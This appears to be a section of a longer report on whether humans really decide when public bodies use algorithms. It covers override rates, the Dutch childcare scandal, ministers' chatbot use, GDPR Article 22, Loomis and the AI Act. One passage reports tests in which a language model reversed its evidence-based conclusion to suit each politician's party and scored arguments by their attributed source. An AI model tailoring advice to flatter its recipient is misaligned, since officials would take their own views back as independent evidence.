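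### Override rates in public agencies

Writers on automated government often quote very low override rates from Europe. In Poland, a computer assigned unemployed people profiles that determined the kinds of help they could get, and job-centre staff reportedly changed fewer than 1% of those profiles. In Spain, police officers reportedly keep the rating from VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of further domestic violence, about 95% of the time. In Catalan prisons, staff reportedly depart from RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, in about 3% of cases.

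These figures are approximate and mostly come from second-hand sources. Comparing them requires knowing what each agency counted as a case and as a change. The figures also depend on the rules for changing a rating. If staff may raise a risk rating but not lower it, for example, the records won't show when they thought a rating was too high. If every change needs a written justification, staff may leave a rating unchanged even when they think it is wrong.

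Even accurate figures would be ambiguous in the same way as the 40 overrides. A Polish counsellor who changed one profile in 200 may have interviewed everybody carefully and found that the computer was nearly always right. That seems unlikely because the profiles were crude, but only evidence about how counsellors worked could rule it out.

Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides better evidence. Staff there see a risk score for each report of abuse or neglect and decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the correct scores would have been. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They must have been using other information, such as what the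 caller had said, so they can't have left all of these decisions to the algorithm. They did miss some errors, though, and the override rate alone would not have shown that they caught any.

Parole agencies can check outcomes more easily than courts, because people on parole are already out of prison. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied parole officers who could depart from the supervision level an algorithm recommended. It compared parolees near the scores at which the recommended level changes, and used the random assignment of officers to cases. When officers chose stricter supervision than recommended, fewer parolees reoffended. This doesn't prove that the officers had spotted the riskiest people, since stricter supervision might reduce reoffending by anyone.

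Removing an algorithm's recommendations can also help show how much they influence decisions. Albright cites a study by Hausman (2024) of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which uses an algorithm when deciding whether to detain or release people. After the agency removed recommendations to release, release rates fell by 50%, although officers had formal authority to release people both before and after. But the algorithm's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the missing recommendations may not account for the whole fall.

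The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that officials can review cases without being able to check an algorithm's judgment. Officials at the tax authority examined by hand the applications that its algorithm had marked as high-risk. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they were not told why an application had received a high score, so they couldn't check whether the suspicion was reasonable. They could only look for irregularities, and a missing signature or receipt would then seem to confirm the score. An audit that covered only whether a human had reviewed these applications would have found nothing wrong. The algorithm was not solely to blame, because Dutch rules at the time allowed the authority to reclaim a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, and officials applied them harshly.

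### Ministers and their chat assistants

Courts and agencies keep a record of the algorithm's recommendation, but when a minister consults a chat assistant, the public record may contain neither the question nor the answer.

The German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses AI chatbots, particularly Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot unstructured ideas and asks it to organise them and add two or three more. He then thinks about the reply and tries again, usually four or five times. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, asked his ministry for the prompts he had written as minister. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) reports that the ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots at all in that role.

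Both statements could be true if the ministry regards this use as private, but it seems unlikely that a digital minister would spend that long organising his thoughts without any of them concerning his job. The German research ministry gave AlgorithmWatch a similar answer about its own minister.

In Britain, *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. The seven questions included which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" means and why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious". Kyle's prompts give little sign that he handed over any decisions, although an answer about slow AI adoption could shape what a minister thinks the problem is.

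Other evidence comes from what politicians choose to mention. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, described trying an AI tool on his government's plans for an "active pension" and called its suggestions astonishing, "even down to specific wording". He didn't name the tool, and his remark doesn't show whether any of the tool's wording ended up in the law.

A decision's resemblance to a chatbot's answer is also weak evidence of who decided. When the Trump administration announced tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out the formula behind them and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. Marsh calls this an extreme and "admittedly unprovable" example of influence. A hurried official could have come up with such a simple formula without a chatbot, just as the fourth officer in the benefits office would have made the same rulings without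 the model.

### The briefing that reaches the minister

A minister who never opens a chat assistant can still receive its advice. Suppose an adviser asks one for options on childcare costs, keeps three of the five it suggests and has it draft a two-page briefing, which the adviser's director shortens. The minister reads the three options carefully, questions her staff and chooses the second, but she has chosen only from options that the assistant suggested and the adviser selected. Searching the minister's account for prompts would not reveal the assistant's role, because the adviser entered them.

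Such tools have been common in government. Redbox, the British civil service's in-house assistant, had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025, according to Marsh, before the government wound it down in favour of commercial products. In-house tools like Redbox can summarise documents, and some can present the summary as a note for the Cabinet. Officials also use AI without recording it, and Marsh cites Tangi and colleagues (2025), who found that this was already widespread in public administration.

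Telling an assistant which minister a briefing is for can also change its conclusions, yet guidance for officials often recommends giving this kind of context. Marsh and a colleague had a language model reply to two politicians' offices that wanted help preparing for a hearing on AI regulation, and asked it to include which position the evidence supported. The model concluded that the evidence favoured strong regulation when replying to the office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, but caution when replying to the office of Merz, of the centre-right CDU. Both replies gave the confidence level as medium.

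The emails also stated each office's concerns, and the instructions told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, so the names alone can't explain the reversal. The reversal did not happen in every test, and the tests were small. But a minister who received such a briefing could mistake her own opinion, repeated back to her, for independent evidence that she was right. If influence were measured by whether the advice changed her mind, the assistant would appear to have had none, even though it might have made her more certain and less willing to listen to objections.

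In the same tests, a model could rate an argument differently depending on its supposed source. An argument for nuclear power scored 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economic institute at a Swiss university, and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. An official who checked the briefing for false statements would not notice this, because neither rating is a factual error.

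### What prompts and drafts could reveal

Governments could require ministers and their staff to keep prompts, replies and drafts, and to disclose them on request. Each kind of record would provide different evidence about who made a decision.

| Record | What it could reveal | What it could not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The minister's prompts | Whether she consulted an assistant, when, and how she put the question | Advice that reached her through her staff |
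| The assistant's replies | Which options and arguments it offered or left out | What she read, and what she already believed |
| Successive drafts of a briefing | What staff kept, cut and added | What they would have written without the assistant |
| A note of her view before the briefing | Whether her view changed | Why it changed |

Dates would be particularly useful. If a minister announced her policy on Monday and asked the assistant about it on Wednesday, the assistant can't have given her the idea. If she asked first and her speech then repeated the assistant's unusual wording, the assistant probably influenced her, though she might have borrowed the wording for a policy she had already chosen.

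Researchers who have the original prompt could also resubmit it many times, with a different minister's name or a neutral version of the question, to see how much the advice depended on the way an official had asked for it. The results might be misleading if the company had since changed the model, so the record should include the model's name and version. The experiment would not show how the minister responded to the advice.

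Disclosure would miss anything ministers and advisers asked on personal accounts, unless the rules covered those accounts. It might even encourage people to use them for the questions they least want published. Marsh asks whether documentation would change behaviour or only create paperwork, and warns that a label saying someone used AI is of little use if readers don't know what to do with it. If every briefing carried the label, a minister would soon stop noticing it.

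A department could borrow from the judge-advisor experiments to learn more. Before a major decision, the minister would write two or three sentences on what she was inclined to do and why. Her staff would mark which options in the briefing came from an AI assistant and list any they had removed. For a few decisions chosen at random, a second team could prepare a briefing without AI. If the two briefings offered different options, the department would know that the drafting method had affected her decision by changing the options she was given.

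## Legal tests of whether a human decided

A court usually has to say whether a person or a machine made one particular decision, whereas a department can compare many decisions to find out how its briefings influence a minister. People's rights can depend on the court's answer. If a machine refused someone a loan, for example, she may be entitled to have a human review the decision.

A bank can give a clerk the right to overrule a credit score and never expect her to use it, so formal authority alone doesn't prove that a human decided. Courts and regulators need a test of practical authority that uses evidence they can get, such as written policies, case records and testimony.

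### Article 22 and the credit score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data-protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

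Article 22 would be easy to avoid if it were read literally. A company could have an employee sign each decision, or it could buy the automated part from another company. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with the second possibility in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had turned a woman down after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but treated the details as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

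The CJEU identified three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU held that "decision" is broad enough to cover calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The third condition depended on what lenders did with the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision.

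The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA worked. The Court therefore attributed the decision to the company whose calculation determines the outcome, even though the bank has the formal authority. This is close to what Aghion and Tirole mean by real authority.

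In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used in an automated credit check. The case was not about when a score counts as a decision.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a compromise text in the Council, where member states negotiate, appears to have dropped the change. The wording of Article 22 had not changed by 27 May 2026, when member states were still discussing the package (Agence Europe, *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*).

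### What would prove strong reliance

The CJEU did not say how to measure strong reliance. It took its finding of strong reliance from the German court's description of what banks do, as a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out.

"In almost all cases" describes an agreement rate, but only for low scores. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 200 of them score too low. The bank refuses 196 of those 200, and also refuses 400 of the other 800 for reasons of its own. Its decisions match the scores only 60% of the time, yet a low score almost always ends an application. Someone who looked at the overall rate would miss this. (These figures are invented.)

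But a 98% refusal rate doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals, because applicants with low scores often have debts that the bank can see for itself. If a court counted refusals in the benefits office, it would conclude that even the officer who would have made the same decisions without the score drew strongly on it.

It would be more informative to compare applicants just above and just below the bank's cut-off, as Angelova and colleagues did with defendants. If the bank lends to 70% of those just above it and 5% of those just below, the cut-off probably explains most of the difference. A court could also ask what happened when SCHUFA corrected a wrong score. But the most useful evidence may be the bank's instructions to staff. If the bank's software rejects applicants with low scores before a clerk sees them, the court doesn't need statistics to tell that no clerk made the decision.

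The judgment applies most clearly to the benefits office if an outside company calculates the fraud score. If officers then refused nearly every high-score claim because of the score, the company's calculation could itself be the automated decision. If the department runs its own model, it can explain the score, and a court would be more likely to ask whether the officer's ruling was a human decision.

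### Authority, competence and meaningful involvement

The policy scholar Ben Green (2021) discusses European data-protection authorities' guidance on Article 22. Under that guidance, human review must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An organisation can't escape Article 22 by having someone routinely apply automated results without actually influencing the outcome.

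All the officers in the example have the authority on paper to overrule the model, but an officer who would get into trouble for doing so has less of it in practice. An officer's competence depends partly on what the office tells her. The Dutch tax officials lacked competence because nobody told them why a risk score was high.

"Actual influence" is harder to apply. An officer who reads every file and agrees with a very good model changes no outcomes, and the same is true of a colleague who signs without reading. The guidance makes sense only if the test is whether the officer would have changed the result if she had found a reason to in the file, and her past rulings may not show that.

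The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes them as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Whether a decision counts as automated still matters, because if it does, people have the right to human intervention and to contest the result. Stricter limits apply to automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

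The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, published draft guidance on the new test on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. The law firm Edwin Coe, in its briefing *AI and recruitment*, expected the final version later that year. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* says that, under the draft, a reviewer should be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* adds that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect.

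The ICO's draft also excludes the people who design a system, because they do their work before any real case arises. This differs from the ordinary sense of deciding. If a benefits manager chooses a rule about payslips, and software applies it to refuse a claim that nobody looks at, the draft would still treat the refusal as automated.

An officer who signs everything should fail the UK test, since her involvement isn't meaningful. But her office could still present her as a trained employee with full authority who reviewed the claim before the decision took effect. To show that her review wasn't meaningful, a regulator would need evidence of how she worked, such as how long she had each file open. In a draft assessment of the guidance's likely impact, the ICO acknowledges evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently (ICO, 2026).

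The Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to refer some requests for Universal Credit advances to its employees. The employees don't see a risk rating when they decide these requests, so their involvement looks meaningful. The requests that the department describes as "approved automatically" look more like automated decisions, but few claimants would contest an approval.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin courtroom

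American courts have instead asked how much a judge may use a score. The best-known example is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when he ruled out probation.

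The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges can't use such scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A score can help a judge assess whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community, but it can't be the deciding factor. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that include COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, for example that the company keeps its method secret and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.

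In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" a score, meaning weigh it along with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. This is almost the distinction between taking advice and delegating. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of COMPAS on the record. She also complained that the court itself didn't understand the tool and had refused a brief from the company that made it.

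The evidence that the judge had not relied on the score was weak. At a later hearing, he said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given it little or no weight. He may have been right, but he was defending his own sentence, and the analysts in Anthropic's trial showed how little such accounts can reveal. The requirement to cite independent factors doesn't help much either. COMPAS scores are based largely on criminal history, so a judge who relied entirely on a high score could usually cite the defendant's record as a separate reason.

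The meaning of "determinative" is also unclear. The benefits officer who weighs the score refuses 20 high-score claims, and would have paid eight of them if they had scored low. If a score is determinative whenever it changes the outcome, she breaks the rule on those eight claims, and officers could lawfully use a score only where it made no difference. If it is determinative only when it is the sole reason, an officer who signs everything can comply by adding a sentence about the file.

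According to the opinion, Wisconsin's corrections department predicted that its staff would disagree with risk scores in about 10% of cases. An auditor using that figure would have reason to look more closely at an officer who had never overridden a score in 1,000 claims. But an expected override rate applies only to the tool and cases it was estimated for, and staff who knew the rate could meet it by overriding one score in ten at random.

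When the records are ambiguous, the result may depend on who has to prove what. In Wisconsin, a defendant must show by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it handles personal data lawfully. If a benefits office kept only scores and rulings, a claimant would probably lose under the Wisconsin rule, but under the GDPR the missing records would count against the office.

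### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include those that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for benefits. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

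These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. EU legislators separated the AI Act changes from the GDPR changes so they could extend this deadline before it passed (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). The AI Act changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They postpone the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for AI used in areas such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

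Article 14 tests only whether someone could have made the decision. A benefits office could meet much of it by giving an officer a screen that explains the score, a button to override it and a training session on automation bias, even if she then signed everything. Knowing about a bias may not protect her from it. In the European hiring and lending experiment, for example, the warning did not make people follow the biased AI less than the fair one.

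### Can people do what the rules require?

Green questions whether people can do this kind of oversight at all. The published version of *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, as Article 22 does. Others require that a person be free to override the system, and others that the person's involvement be meaningful.

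Green argues that none of these approaches works. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having a person review them superficially. People who are free to override an algorithm often can't tell when they should. Measures meant to make review meaningful, such as explanations and warnings about automation bias, don't reliably help.

He also thinks that such rules do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. If a fraud model leads to wrongful refusals, the agency can blame the officer who signed them, even though she had little chance of spotting the errors. *Loomis* fits this pattern. The court listed serious doubts about COMPAS but let judges keep using it, assuming they would take those doubts into account.

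Green's claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is a little too general. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County were less likely to follow wrong scores, and a tenth of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did better than the algorithm. But the other judges did worse, so a legislator can't assume that a given group of officials will oversee an algorithm reliably.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) proposes that agencies test whether staff still notice a system's failures after using it repeatedly, monitor overreliance once the system is in use, and make sure that staff can use their right to override it in practice. The timing of the test matters because, in research Spatola reports, AI that gave direct answers was associated with greater reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting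 even obvious errors.

Green's proposal already includes part of this. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win approval after a public review. A duty to test would therefore answer his objection that oversight rules rest on an unproven assumption, but not all of his concerns about legitimacy. He thinks governments should not use some algorithms, such as those that violate fundamental rights, even with good oversight.

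In the benefits office, such a test might give officers a few recommendations that the file plainly contradicts. Suppose they catch nine out of ten in their first week with the model and four out of ten after six months. Unless the law set a pass mark, the office could publish the second figure and change nothing. Somebody outside the office should also choose the errors, since an agency that has just bought a system has a reason to pick easy ones. Even a good result would describe the officers as a group, so a claimant who wanted to know whether anyone had read her file would still need a record of how her case was handled.
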